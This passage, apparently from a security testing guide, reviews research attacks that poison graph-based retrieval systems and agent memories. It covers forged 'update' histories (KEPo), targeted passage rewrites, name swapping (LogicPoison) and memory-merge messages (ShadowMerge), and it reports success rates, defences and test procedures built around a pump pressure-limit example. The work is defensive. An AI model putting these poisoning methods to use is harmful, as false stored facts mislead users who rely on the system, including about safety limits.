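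A plain count treats all questions as equally important. If the team weights the pressure question 10 and the others 1, (Pump P4, maximum pressure, 6 bar) scores 10 because it serves only that question. It then moves ahead of relation 2, which scores 3.

### What GragPoison achieved

The table compares the two attacks on Microsoft GraphRAG. GPT-4o wrote the false texts, and GPT-4o-mini ran the system. Any wrong answer again counted as a success. Text length is the number of tokens the attacker added per targeted question.

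| Dataset | PoisonedRAG success | GragPoison success | PoisonedRAG tokens | GragPoison tokens | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 57.6% | 89.2% | 148.3 | 122.3 | 18% |
| Geographic | 59.3% | 76.1% | 154.2 | 104.7 | 32% |
| Medical | 58.9% | 75.8% | 164.8 | 133.0 | 19% |
| Cyber-security | 68.4% | 96.4% | 138.4 | 116.5 | 16% |

GragPoison saved the most text on the geographic questions, where it used 68% of the baseline's text, or 32% less. Liang and colleagues' introduction puts the saving at 68%, which their own figures don't support. With the smaller Llama 3.1-8B as the attacker's model, the savings were larger, from 37% to 58%, but the success rate on geographic questions dropped to 58.7%, mainly because the smaller model made more mistakes in identifying which facts the questions depended on.

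Any efficiency gain comes from using one false relation against several questions. Each false relation served between 2.3 and 3.4 questions on average, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the efficiency depends on such overlaps. An attacker who cares only about the pressure limit at Site A would not get this gain.

An attacker who wants a specific wrong answer, such as 16 bar, needs the targeted version of the attack, which makes that answer one of the supporting entities. This version succeeded on 73.8% to 95.0% of questions, but needed more text than PoisonedRAG on the MuSiQue and geographic questions. Oddly, PoisonedRAG's targeted success rates are identical to its untargeted ones on all four datasets, which could happen only if every wrong answer was exactly the one the attacker wanted. The untargeted results are therefore safer to rely on.

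Increasing the number of supporting relations from none to three raised the attack's success rate by 40 to 60%, while going from five to ten added only about 1%. Duplicating the false text hardly helped. Spreading the texts over different chunks gave the extraction model several chances to pick up the relation, and without this the success rate fell by 4.2 points on average. Testers who put all their false statements into one paragraph may therefore underestimate the risk.

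The later date was the most effective device in the wording. Removing it cut success by an average of 18.3 points, compared with 11.6 for removing the reason and 7.0 for removing the explicit denial of the old fact. The date's effect varied widely, from 32.9 points on the cyber-security questions to 4.9 on the medical ones.

GragPoison did about as well on LightRAG and nano-GraphRAG, and it succeeded on 87.8% of 130 questions that needed three steps instead of two. Its success rate changed little between a quarter of the MuSiQue documents (92.5%) and all of them (89.2%). However, all the graphs were small and sparse. The geographic graph had 2,744 entities and 599 relations, fewer than one link per entity on average, and even the densest of the four averaged about one and a half. Five extra links have a large effect in such a graph, but an attacker could need far more in a company's store,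 where a common pump might have hundreds. Graph attacks also don't always beat plain text poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), both kinds of attack had the same budget, and the graph attack succeeded 22 times in 150 while the text attack succeeded 33 times.

### Defences tried against GragPoison

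Liang and colleagues tested five defences, and only one made a large difference.

| Defence | Effect on GragPoison |
|---|---|
| Reword each question before the search | Success fell by 0 to 2.9 points |
| Let the answering model use its own knowledge | Success fell by 0.9 to 5.8 points |
| Generate three answers and compare their reasoning | Stopped roughly 10% of attacks on geographic and medical questions; ineffective on cyber-security |
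| Flag added text by its perplexity | Close to guessing for text from GPT-4o |
| Label each passage with a trust score | Success on MuSiQue fell from 89.2% to 45.7% |

Rewording the question disrupts attacks that copy its text, but a question about Site A's pump leads to the same entities however the user phrases it. Comparing three answers fails when the false relation dominates the retrieved material, because the model then bases all three on it.

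The paper tested perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, as a way to detect machine-written poison. Poison written by Llama 3.1-8B differed slightly from clean text, but catching 80% of it also meant flagging 60% of the clean text. The result would be hard to reproduce because the only scoring tool the paper names is cl100k_base, a tokeniser, which splits text into pieces but can't score it.

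To test trust scores, Liang and colleagues attached a note to each passage, rating it 5 out of 5 if it was clean and 3 out of 5 if it came from a questionable source. Nearly half the attacks succeeded even though the labels were correct, because the researchers knew which passages were poisoned. A maintenance team without that knowledge would have to score by source, so a false figure sent from a supplier's hijacked mailbox would get the supplier's rating of 5. The researchers also don't report how the labels affected answers that depended on true but low-rated passages.

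### KEPo and forged histories

GragPoison's most effective technique was to give a false claim a later date. Chen and colleagues based their attack, KEPo (Knowledge Evolution Poison), on the same idea. It presents a false fact as the latest step in a plausible history.

The attacker first asks the target system the question and notes its normal answer, so this attack requires an account or a public chat page as well as a way to add documents. A language model then extracts the true fact from the answer, gives it a date, and writes a history that passes through it. For Pump P4, the history might run like this:

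| Stage | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier state | The first P4s had a limit of 4 bar | Invented |
| Link | A steel housing made a higher limit possible | Invented |
| Existing fact | The limit is 6 bar | True |
| Link | New tests showed that 6 bar was too cautious | Invented |
| Latest state | The limit is now 16 bar | False |

The finished text also cites an authoritative-looking source. The extraction model can attach the true fact in the middle to the existing graph, so the false fact doesn't end up in a small, isolated community.

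Chen and colleagues explain the design through conditional perplexity, which measures how surprising a text Y is to a model that has already read X:

C-PPL(Y | X) = p(Y | X)^(−1/|Y|)

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to Y, and |Y| is the number of tokens in Y. They argue that a gradual history has a lower value than a sudden contradiction and therefore blends in better. In an invented example, the bare false claim has 20 tokens and a probability of 10⁻²⁰, which gives a value of 10. Adding a 20-token link in front of it, with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, lowers the value for all 40 tokens to about 2.8, assuming, as the proof does, that the false claim is almost certain once the model has read the link. But if the link were as improbable as the bare claim, the value would still drop to about 3.2, because the formula averages the surprise over twice as many tokens. Most of the reduction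 in this example therefore comes from length. The argument also is not direct evidence of whether an extraction model will store the claim.

The experiments are better evidence. GPT-4o wrote the false texts. The table shows success rates averaged over MuSiQue and two newer datasets, one of lesser-known fiction and one of clinical guidelines. It includes KEPo in its basic form, which uses a separate history for each question.

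| Attack | nano-GraphRAG, local | nano-GraphRAG, global | LightRAG, local | LightRAG, global | HippoRAG 2 | Plain RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 40.1% | 10.7% | 33.1% | 27.2% | 45.6% | 79.8% |
| CorruptRAG | 54.1% | 18.7% | 57.8% | 42.3% | 52.4% | 79.9% |
| GragPoison | 53.8% | 10.7% | 49.1% | 36.9% | 46.9% | 79.5% |
| KEPo | 72.2% | 31.7% | 65.3% | 50.3% | 61.7% | 79.8% |

KEPo leads on every graph system and ties with the other attacks on plain RAG. Its lead over GragPoison comes mostly from the fiction and guideline texts, and on MuSiQue with local search the two are within about three points of each other. Chen and colleagues' version of GragPoison may be weaker than the original, because they had to rebuild it from its published description and used one false text per target, whereas Liang and colleagues wrote several for each relation.

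False documents had less effect on global search, because it ranks whole communities and one short document seldom dominates a community's summary. This result may not apply to Microsoft GraphRAG, which processes the community reports in batches, whereas nano-GraphRAG uses only the top-ranked communities. Global search in Microsoft GraphRAG therefore needs separate testing.

The history accounts for much of KEPo's success. On the fiction questions, using LightRAG with local search, KEPo succeeded 63.3% of the time. Without the two linking passages, it succeeded 36.6% of the time, almost the same as PoisonedRAG's 36.8%. The false text rarely had to rank first. On the clinical questions, it was LightRAG's top local result only 4.9% of the time and in the top ten 69.1% of the time, yet the attack succeeded on 57.4% of those questions.

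An attacker needs few resources. Success levelled off once a text reached 100 to 120 words. With local search, texts written by Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, worked nearly as well as GPT-4o's. The choice of answering model mattered little. Local-search success on LightRAG ranged from 56.9% to 76.1%, depending on the dataset and on whether the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3-14B or Llama 3.1-8B. None of these is a leading model in late 2026, so a team should repeat the test with the model it uses. A version of KEPo that links the histories for several questions added only one or two points on average.

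Chen and colleagues also report success rates for only the questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack. Under this measure, KEPo's average success rate against nano-GraphRAG's local search falls from 72.2% to 63.1%. This measure is better for a security test because spoiling an answer that was already wrong does little extra harm.

None of the three defences tested against KEPo lowered its success rate by more than 0.6 points. The defences were rewording the question, telling the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text, and filtering out text that looks like a command. The result is unsurprising, because a KEPo text contains no commands and doesn't depend on the exact wording of the question. The tests did not include trust scores or a check on who supplied the document.

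### Telling a forged update from a real one

Suppose the manufacturer finds cracks in several P4 housings and lowers the limit from 6 bar to 4. The real notice, like a KEPo text, has a recent date, withdraws the old figure, gives a reason and refers to tests. A filter trained to reject texts with these features would also reject the safety notice, and the engineer would keep running the pump at 6 bar.

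Graphiti has the opposite weakness because it favours the newer fact. It would accept a forged notice as promptly as the manufacturer's genuine one.

Such updates are ordinary in building regulations, where official guidance changes by amendment and several official editions of the same provision can be in circulation at once. He's thesis includes a small test that gave invented amendment notices to LightRAG, which used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to answer. All 18 answers repeated the notice, but many still gave the correct value, so a scoring rule that checked only the number passed them. Testers therefore have to check for the false notice as well as the false figure.

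A false notice can be worded just like a real one, so a test should vary the source and keep the wording the same. In a copy of the system, the testers give an invented pump a pressure limit of 6 bar. They then write two update notices that are identical except for the new limit, which is 5 bar in one and 7 bar in the other. They submit the first through the approved route for manufacturers' notices and the second through the shared folder that collects email attachments. After rebuilding the graph, they ask the system for the limit. They then repeat the test with the figures swapped, to check that the system wasn't just choosing the lower number.

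If the answer follows the approved route both times, the source is affecting the result. If the answer stays at 6 bar, the system is blocking real updates along with forged ones. In a further run, the email notice is dated one day later than the approved notice. If the answer changes to the emailed figure, the system is giving more weight to recency than to source, and anyone who can write to that folder can override the manufacturer by choosing a later date.

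## Testing extraction, entity matching and merging

An attacker can corrupt a knowledge graph without adding a document, either by changing a few words in one that is already trusted or by sending a chat message that an agent's memory will merge with a true fact. In both cases the damage happens while software turns text into nodes and links, so testers need to compare graphs as well as answers.

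### How wording changes what a model extracts

A maintenance note might read, "Site A runs Pump P4 with a C2 controller. The pump has a limit of 6 bar." To extract (Pump P4, maximum pressure, 6 bar), the model must link "the pump" to Pump P4. Linguists call it coreference when two expressions refer to the same thing, and small edits to the text can make the model get it wrong.

| Edit | What the model might store |
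|---|---|
| "The pump" becomes "the unit" | A 6 bar limit for the controller, or for a new node called "unit" |
| "Pump P4" becomes "the P4 model" in one document | A second node, so that facts about one pump sit in two places |
| "has a limit" becomes "had a limit" | A past limit that no longer applies |
| A long remark goes in between the sentences | A limit with no pump, if the second sentence now falls in the next chunk |

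A reader would hardly notice any of these edits, and their effect depends on the model. Because extraction varies between runs on identical text, the tester should first build the graph twice from the unedited documents and count the differences, then make the edit and build it a third time. The third graph is good evidence that the edit had an effect only if it differs from the first two by much more than they differ from each other.

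### Rewriting passages to control one answer

*A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* describes two attacks on graphs that GPT-4o-mini extracts. The first aims at a particular question:

1. The attacker picks an entity from the question, such as Pump P4.
2. They score each community that contains the entity and choose the highest: V = (1 + D)(1 + C) / log(1 + L). D is the entity's number of links within the community, C measures how often the shortest routes between other nodes pass through it, and L is the length of the community's report.
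3. They collect the text chunks behind the entity and its immediate neighbours.
4. They rank the chunks, giving a weight of 0.5 to the entity's importance in that neighbourhood, 0.3 to similarity to the question and 0.2 to emotional tone.
5. GPT-4o rewrites the top chunks, changing facts or tone but keeping the style.

Links affect the score in step 2 much more than length does. Lengthening a report from 200 words to 400 lowers the score by only about 12%.

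The paper assumes the attacker can't see the graph, but steps 2 to 4 all need measurements from a graph. An attacker who can read the documents could build a substitute graph, so testers should list read access to the documents as a requirement.

| Text | Success rate | PoisonedRAG on the same text | Words changed (fewest) | Words changed (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Little Prince* | 93.1% | 71.5% | 48 | 155 |
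| Wikipedia on the 2007–2008 financial crisis | 89.5% | 68.9% | 76 | 325 |
| Wikipedia on the Japanese asset price bubble | 91.2% | 70.8% | 113 | 334 |

The paper's headline claim combines the best success rate, 93.1%, with the smallest edit, 48 words. The average success rate, 91.3%, and the average edit lengths, 155 to 334 words, are a better guide. Each text had only 20 to 30 questions, so one question changes the success rate by three to five percentage points.

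The reported share of text changed is also doubtful. The paper puts *The Little Prince* at 94,496 words, but English translations have roughly 17,000, so the figure looks like a count of characters. If so, 48 words would be about 0.3% of the book rather than under 0.06%.

The edits are concentrated in very few chunks, which matters more to a defender than the total amount of editing. Rewriting only the top-ranked chunk gave a success rate of 55.8%. Rewriting two raised it to 81.3% and three to 91.2%, and rewriting more added little.

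### Breaking references throughout a graph

The second attack in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* has no target question. A language model finds the chains of coreference in each chunk and proposes small rewrites that weaken them, for example by replacing a pronoun with a vague noun or altering the form of a name. The attacker keeps the rewrite with the highest score:

I = 0.25 × (entities changed) + 0.25 × (relations changed) + 0.5 × (1 − similarity)

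The first two terms compare what a model extracts from the old and new versions of the chunk. According to the paper, the third term keeps the meaning close to the original. As printed, it does the opposite, because 1 − similarity grows as the texts move apart. Anyone reproducing the attack will have to try the third term both as printed and corrected to match the paper's description.

Changing 32 words in *The Little Prince* and 60 in Wikipedia's article on the Russo-Ukrainian War reduced accuracy from 95% to 50% on Microsoft GraphRAG and from 90% to 45% on LightRAG. Swapping words for synonyms without regard to coreference reduced it only to 85% on both systems. The synonym test also involved rebuilding the graph from slightly different text, so the effect of rebuilding was small.

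The figures on damage to the graph are harder to interpret. With Microsoft GraphRAG, 196 of the war article's 347 nodes and 105 of its 379 links survived. Sixty changed words seem too few to remove 151 nodes, so some of the loss is probably ordinary variation between runs. The paper doesn't report how much the graph changes when it is rebuilt from unedited text.

The researchers also tried to detect both attacks with a perplexity filter and with a language model acting as a classifier. For the second attack, they compared the meanings of the old and new chunks as well. No method found more than 12% of the poisoned text. A defender who has the old chunk can instead find every edit with an ordinary word-by-word comparison. This doesn't show which edits are hostile, but it leaves a reviewer with 60 words to read instead of a whole article.

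### LogicPoison and swapped names

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LogicPoison*, leave the sentences alone and swap the names in them. Their method has two ways of choosing names:

- **By frequency.** A standard tagging program labels every name in the documents as a person, place, organisation, date and so on. Within each type, the attacker takes the 5% of names that occur in the most documents, since these are likely to have many links in the graph.
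- **By question.** A language model lists the entities that matter for answering each target question, and the attacker keeps those that occur in the documents.

The attacker then arranges the chosen names of each type in a ring and replaces every mention of a name with the next name in the ring. A person's name always replaces another person's name, so the text stays grammatical and plausible.

A complete swap doesn't have to break the links between facts, although Xiao and colleagues argue that the swap breaks them. Suppose Site A uses Pump P4, which has a limit of 6 bar, and Site B uses Pump P9, which has a limit of 16 bar.

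| Swap | What the documents now state about Site A | Answer for Site A |
|---|---|---|
| P4 and P9, everywhere | It uses P9, which has a limit of 6 bar | 6 bar (correct) |
| Site A and Site B, everywhere | It uses P9, which has a limit of 16 bar | 16 bar (wrong) |
| P4 and P9, but not in the pump manuals | It uses P9, which has a limit of 16 bar | 16 bar (wrong) |

Swapping the pumps' names everywhere doesn't change the graph's shape. The question and the expected answer keep the old names, so the system's answer goes wrong if the swap changes a name that appears in either. It also goes wrong if the swap misses some mentions, such as a surname on its own.

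The paper's worked example is an incomplete swap. It replaces the film director Luis Mandoki with Quentin Tarantino, and the system then gives Tarantino's birthplace instead of Mandoki's. The full procedure would also put Tarantino's name in the text about Mandoki's birth, so the path would still lead to Mexico City unless the swap had renamed the city too.

The experiments used 500 multi-step reasoning questions from each of three public datasets. The table shows results with GPT-4o-mini as the model. A language model judged whether each answer matched the correct one, and any mismatch counted as a successful attack. GFM-RAG, one of the systems tested, searches the graph with a neural network trained on many other graphs.

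| Dataset | Attack | Plain RAG | Microsoft GraphRAG | GFM-RAG | HippoRAG 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | PoisonedRAG | 72.8% | 80.0% | 70.4% | 66.0% |
| HotpotQA | LogicPoison | 91.6% | 92.2% | 78.0% | 66.2% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | PoisonedRAG | 83.4% | 77.4% | 56.6% | 70.4% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | LogicPoison | 91.6% | 95.6% | 76.0% | 71.8% |
| MuSiQue | PoisonedRAG | 77.8% | 77.6% | 74.8% | 68.0% |
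| MuSiQue | LogicPoison | 99.2% | 97.0% | 93.4% | 88.0% |

As in the GragPoison tests, these rates include an unknown share of ordinary errors. A weak attack that only adds the question to the documents gives a rough idea of that share. It produced a rate of 15.6% on 2WikiMultihopQA with Microsoft GraphRAG, so LogicPoison's 95.6% can't be mostly ordinary error. However, LogicPoison's lead over PoisonedRAG almost disappears against HippoRAG 2 on two of the three datasets.

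LogicPoison works about as well against plain RAG, which has no graph to damage, as against graph-based RAG. This fits the simpler explanation that questions and documents no longer use the same names. Xiao and colleagues report that the share of questions for which HippoRAG 2 retrieved every entity in the reasoning chain fell from 87.1% to 2.6%. If they measured this by matching the original names, renaming alone would lower the share.

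Only somebody who controls the whole collection, or the script that prepares it, could carry out this attack. HotpotQA's documents contain 71,508 names, so an attacker who targets the most frequent 5% must replace about 3,600 names throughout the collection. Choosing names only by question was nearly as effective in one comparison (91.4%, against 95.6% for both methods together), but the attacker must still edit every document that mentions them. Testers should therefore try the attack on the import software, and ask a few control questions with known answers after each import.

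Rewording the questions lowered LogicPoison's success by at most one point. A perplexity test did little better than chance, but its scoring tool raises the same doubt as in the GragPoison tests.

### How agent memories merge entities and relations

An agent's memory grows one message at a time, so it has to match names continually. *H-Mem* (2026) describes a typical procedure. The software first looks for a node with exactly the same name and a compatible type. If there is none, it compares the new name with existing names and aliases by shared words and approximate spelling. If it finds a close enough match, it merges the two and saves the new name as an alias. Otherwise it creates a new node. It links each node to the message it came from, and stores each relation with a label, a weight, a time and its supporting evidence.

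A saved alias affects later messages. If the memory stores "feed pump" as a name for Pump P4, it may attach facts about another feed pump to P4 from then on. *Time and Space* adds that the evidence showing who or what a name refers to can arrive months later. By then, the team would have to work out which facts belong to which pump, which may be impossible without the original messages.

Relations need merging too. People write "maximum pressure", "pressure limit" and "rated pressure" for the same thing, and a memory that treats these as three relations will miss facts. But looser matching also merges in "test pressure", which is a different quantity. *CALM* (2026), a design for managing conflicting memories, notes more generally that similarity in meaning doesn't make two claims equivalent.

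To test matching and merging, the tester enters facts about two invented pumps with similar names, then facts about one pump under two names. They also enter two pairs of relations, one that should merge and one that shouldn't. The numbers of wrong and missed merges indicate how much the matching rules would help an attacker.

### ShadowMerge

*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) presents a memory system that extracts and consolidates facts from conversations, with a variant that stores them as a graph. Luo and colleagues tested their attack, ShadowMerge, mainly on the graph variant. The attacker shares a memory with the victim and sends one ordinary message, aiming to store a relation with the same entity and relation type as a true one but a different value, such as (Pump P4, maximum pressure, 9 bar) alongside the true 6 bar. The memory keeps both relations, and the answering model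 has to choose between them.

The false relation has to meet three conditions:

- **Extracted.** The model must turn the message into the intended relation. From a casual remark it might store nothing, or only that a user mentioned a pump.
- **Merged.** Entity matching must attach the relation to the existing Pump P4 node, and relation matching must treat its label as equivalent to "maximum pressure", or at least retrieve the two together.
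- **Retrieved.** A search for the victim's question must return the false relation, in these tests among the top ten.

The attacker can't see the graph, so they prepare the message with public models and documents. They first choose an entity from the target question by multiplying three estimates, each between 0 and 1: how reliably a model extracts the name, how rarely the name refers to anything else, and how often likely questions would reach the entity. If "Pump P4" scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, the product is 0.65. If "P4" is also the name of a car park, the second score might drop to 0.3 and the product to 0.22. The attacker then picks a relation label that the memory is likely to merge with the true one, and a conflicting value in the same format. A program generates many phrasings and keeps those that match the target question closely, match unrelated questions poorly and read like normal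 text.

The tests covered medical research questions (PubMedQA), product recommendations (WebShop) and simulated work with software tools (ToolEmu). GPT-5.5 extracted the relations and answered the questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the results. For each of 113 entities, Luo and colleagues filled a fresh memory with 20 background interactions, one true interaction about the entity and then the attack. They then asked five questions about the entity and ten unrelated ones. An attack counted as successful only if it produced the answer or tool call the attacker wanted.

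| Attack | PubMedQA | WebShop | ToolEmu | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowMerge | 94.5% | 90.0% | 97.0% | 93.8% |
| GragPoison, adapted to chat | 13.0% | 62.5% | 55.0% | 43.5% |
| MINJA, adapted (an attack on plain-text memories) | 15.5% | 72.5% | 0.0% | 29.3% |
| Plain false statement | 35.0% | 44.1% | 7.6% | 28.9% |

ShadowMerge's average was 50.3 points above that of the best competing attack. On WebShop, where the adapted MINJA did better than GragPoison, the lead was only 17.5 points. The competing attacks scored low partly because they weren't designed for a shared graph memory. Accuracy on the unrelated questions was 97.3% after ShadowMerge, compared with 98.4% without an attack, so a general quality check would probably miss the attack.

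The memory extracted and merged the false relation in 95.8% of cases and retrieved it in 94.8%. The false relation was the top result in 91.6% of the retrievals. The retrieval rate was only slightly above the final success rate, so once the false relation reached the prompt, it nearly always determined the answer. These rates don't measure how often the true relation was also in the prompt, so they don't show whether the model preferred the false value or didn't see the true one.

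On a smaller sample of 30 entities, Luo and colleagues replaced each part of the method with a cruder version. The average success rate was 91.3% with the full method, 56.7% with a simple choice of entity, 54.0% with a conflict written from a template, and 55.3% when a plain paraphrase of the relation replaced the search for a good phrasing. The drops were largest on ToolEmu, where the plain paraphrase reduced the success rate to 12%. So if a tester types "the limit is 9 bar" into the chat and sees no effect, a more careful attack might still succeed.

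Changing the models had less effect. Success was about 95% to 97% when DeepSeek-V4 Pro or Gemini 3.1 Pro answered, and 86% and 96%, respectively, when they did the extraction. With the background interactions doubled to 40, success was 90%. But a memory of this size is still tiny, and an older company memory could hold many more relations competing for the top ten places.

Luo and colleagues also tried Graphiti with ten of the ToolEmu entities. It extracted every false relation but merged and retrieved only 80% of them, and the attack succeeded on 80% of the questions, compared with 92% on Mem0. Graphiti is designed to expire outdated facts but doesn't always do so. In the adversarial tests of *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting*, it passed 24% of the cases with time qualifiers and 13% of those in which a reworded statement replaced an earlier fact. After entering a false limit, the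 tester should therefore check in the graph whether Graphiti treats the old value, the new one or both as current.

The paper's abstract refers to several input-side defences, but the experiments include only one, in which a model rewords the attacker's message before storage. The attack's average success rate was 91.3% both with and without rewording. The rate fell by 10 points on WebShop and rose by 2 and 8 on the other two datasets. Each dataset has 50 questions, so 10 points is five questions. A faithful rewording keeps the false value that causes the harm. Luo and colleagues suggest checking the relations themselves, including who may write them, but did not test this.

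### Two pressure limits for Pump P4

After a successful attack, the maintenance team's store contains two facts under one relation:

- (Pump P4, maximum pressure, 6 bar)
- (Pump P4, maximum pressure, 9 bar)

The same pair of conflicting values can appear without an attacker. Manufacturers often test equipment above its working limit. If a manual gives a working limit of 6 bar and a factory test pressure of 9 bar, a memory that merges "test pressure" into "maximum pressure" will store both values as the maximum.

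Three checks might catch the problem. A type check tests whether the head is a pump and the value is a number with a pressure unit. A single-value rule allows each pump only one current maximum pressure. In a source comparison, a person or program reads the passages the values came from and compares what they describe and who wrote them.

| How 9 bar got there | Type check | Single-value rule | Source comparison |
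|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague's chat message gave a false limit | Misses it | Finds the conflict, but not which value is false | Catches it if the manual outranks chat |
| The memory merged test pressure with maximum pressure | Misses it | Finds the conflict | Catches it only by reading the passage, since both values come from the manual |
| The memory merged another maker's P4 with this one | Misses it, since both are pumps | Finds the conflict | Catches it if the passages name the makers |
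| Somebody changed 6 to 9 in the manual before import | Misses it | Misses it, because only 9 bar is in the store | Misses it, unless the team has another copy of the manual |
| The manufacturer really raised the limit | Accepts it, correctly | Raises a false alarm | Shows that the newer notice comes from the manufacturer |

The type check accepts 9 bar in every row, though it would catch a limit of "9 °C" or "Supplier B". *MemGraphRAG* (2026) proposes a seemingly stricter test, which activates a triple only after its schema has occurred often enough across the documents. That test would also accept 9 bar, because the team's manuals often give a pump's maximum pressure in bar and the test doesn't check the number.

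The single-value rule works only if relations with the same meaning have been merged. If the store has 6 bar under "maximum pressure" and 9 bar under "pressure limit", each relation has one value and the rule finds nothing. A false claim can also be in the relation's label instead of its value. In a medical example from Luo and colleagues, the poisoned relation has the label "not_crucial", which contradicts the true relation without giving it a second value. The rule can't apply to "uses", because a site may use several pumps. Even for pressure, it needs to convert units, or it will flag 6 bar and 600 kPa as a conflict.

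A system that finds a conflict still needs a way to choose which value to keep. *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a check that runs when the memory saves a new item. A language model compares the item with its nearest neighbours and looks for contradictions, including numerical ones. Depending on which evidence is stronger, the system then updates the old entry, rejects the new one or flags both for a person. Flagging is safest for a pressure limit, provided the system doesn't give engineers either figure in the meantime.

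Other designs favour the newer fact, so the result depends on the order in which facts arrive. *ElephantBroker* (2026) ends the old fact's validity when the system takes in its replacement. If the team imports a ten-year-old manual today and the system treats the manual's pressure limit for a pump as a replacement, the current limit expires. *Time is Not a Label* (2026) criticises plain timestamps for treating all relations alike. Preferring the latest value makes sense for a pump's last service date, but its pressure limit should rarely change.

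*FadeMem* (2026) weakens the older of two contradictory memories gradually, multiplying its strength by

exp(−ρ × min(age gap / W, 1))

ρ sets how strong the effect is, and W is a window in days. Suppose ρ is 1 and W is 30 days. The true value of 6 bar has been in the store for three years when the false value of 9 bar arrives, so the true value's strength is multiplied by 0.37. The team notices and enters 6 bar again the next day. The age gap is now one day, so the false value's strength is multiplied by only 0.97. The formula weakens a long-established fact far more than a day-old error, so a prompt correction leaves both values in the store at almost equal strength. A tester can check for this by correcting one false value after a day and another after two months, then asking for both limits.

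## Testing retrieval from a knowledge graph

An attacker who can edit a curated graph can write a false triple directly, rather than relying on its extraction from a false document. The retriever still has to select that triple for the model's prompt. Attackers can influence retrieval by inserting triples that lead from the question to a wrong answer, deleting links that lead to the right one, or rewording the question so that the search starts in the wrong place.

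### Attacks on graphs before language models

Researchers attacked knowledge graphs well before language models read from them. Many earlier systems reasoned with embeddings alone. TransE, for example, treats a relation as a movement through the embedding space from a known entity, and predicts missing facts by ranking every entity by its distance from the point where the movement ends.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding*, tried to make such guesses fail. They chose 100 true facts that were missing from the graph, worked out which shift in an entity's vector would make each fact look least plausible, and ranked possible edits by how far they would push the vector that way in training. On WN18, a graph of word meanings, deleting one well-chosen triple per fact cut the share of these facts that TransE ranked in its top ten from 70%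 to 26%. Deleting one at random left the share almost unchanged, at 71%. Adding six triples per fact cut it only to 53%. The attack did less damage on FB15K, a general graph with more facts per entity, where four deletions per fact cut the share from 49% to 37%.

Xi, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, moved on to questions with several conditions, such as how to stop malware that targets a certain program and launches a certain kind of attack. Their attack, ROAR, adds false facts near the entities in the question or misleads the person who writes the question. For example, a malware author can give the malware an extra behaviour, which an analyst then notices and adds to the question. A 2021 paper on ROAR, *Towards Robust Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, had already tested both methods and their combination, with at most 100 false facts per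 attack.

For questions about medical treatments, the attacker's chosen answer was among the system's top five answers 10% of the time before the attack. This rose to 86% with false facts, 94% with misleading evidence and 97% with both. The 2023 paper by Xi and colleagues presents the 97% as a success rate, but being in the top five is a much weaker result than being the system's answer. As a defence, they removed the facts that fitted worst with their neighbours. Removing 30% of the graph weakened the attack but also reduced top-five accuracy on untargeted questions about software vulnerabilities from 100% to 72%.

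In all these systems, a false fact takes effect only when the owner retrains the embeddings, and the attacker has to estimate how the fact will change the vectors. ROAR's attacker does this by training a similar system on a partial copy of the graph. In most KG-RAG systems, the answering model instead reads the retrieved triples as text, so a false triple can change an answer as soon as the retriever finds it.

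This change also helps defenders, who can read the prompt and see which triple caused an error, whereas an embedding spreads the effect of one fact over many numbers. The answering model can also use what it learned in training to reject a false triple or compensate for a missing one. The older attacks still matter where a retriever has trained parts, such as the small network that scores triples in SubgraphRAG.

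### Inserting a path to a wrong answer

Zhao and colleagues designed their insertion attack for KG-RAG. It has three steps:

1. **Choose wrong answers.** GPT-4 suggests incorrect but plausible answers to the question. Software matches them to names already in the graph and keeps five. For the limit at Site A, these could be the limits of other pumps, such as 10 bar and 16 bar.
2. **Find relation paths.** A language model trained on the graph proposes chains of relations that could answer the question, such as (uses, maximum pressure).
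3. **Complete the paths.** Software follows each chain up to its last link. From Site A, "uses" leads to Pump P4. The software then attaches a wrong answer there with the last relation, giving (Pump P4, maximum pressure, 16 bar).

When the graph has too few places to attach an answer, the software picks a random entity as a bridge and inserts every link itself. It might add (Site A, uses, Supplier B) and (Supplier B, maximum pressure, 16 bar). These triples use only existing names and relations, but a schema that checks types would reject both because a supplier isn't a pump. It would accept a triple attached to the real Pump P4.

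One of the paper's example questions is which language people speak in the place that appointed Michelle Bachelet to a government position. Before the attack, RoG correctly answered Spanish. After the attack, it retrieved paths from Chile to Italian, Portuguese, French, German and Dutch, and another that gave Bachelet German nationality. It then answered Italian, German, French and Spanish, and left out two of the five false answers, Portuguese and Dutch.

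The attacker inserted up to four triples for each of the five wrong answers, or up to 20 per question. WebQSP is a public set of questions about Freebase, a large general knowledge graph. Each question comes with a subgraph of 4,228 triples on average, so the attack adds at most about 0.5% to a subgraph of that size.

This percentage understates the attack. If Pump P4 has one true limit and the attacker adds five false ones, five of the six values at the end of the path are false, however large the rest of the graph is. About 65% of WebQSP's questions need only one link, so for most questions the inserted triple links the subject directly to a wrong answer. The researchers also poisoned a separate subgraph for each question. Attacking all 1,628 test questions in one shared graph could take up to 32,560 triples, which an editor would be more likely to notice.

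### How much the answers changed

The table gives results on WebQSP. F1 combines precision, the share of the system's answers that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct answers that it gives. In the random test, the researchers inserted 20 triples linking the question's entity to randomly chosen entities.

| System | F1 before | F1 after random triples | F1 after attack | Relative loss from attack | Attacker's answer ranked first |
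|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 70.3 | 67.4 | 38.1 | 46% | 42.8% |
| SubgraphRAG | 66.9 | 66.1 | 50.2 | 25% | 18.9% |
| G-retriever | 52.4 | 52.2 | 46.3 | 12% | 15.0% |
| GCR | 71.1 | 70.1 | 63.9 | 10% | 14.4% |

Random triples did little harm, so where false triples are placed matters more than how many there are. Inserting more than four per wrong answer did little further damage. Losses were generally smaller on CWQ, a harder set of questions, where RoG's F1 fell from 54.9 to 36.5.

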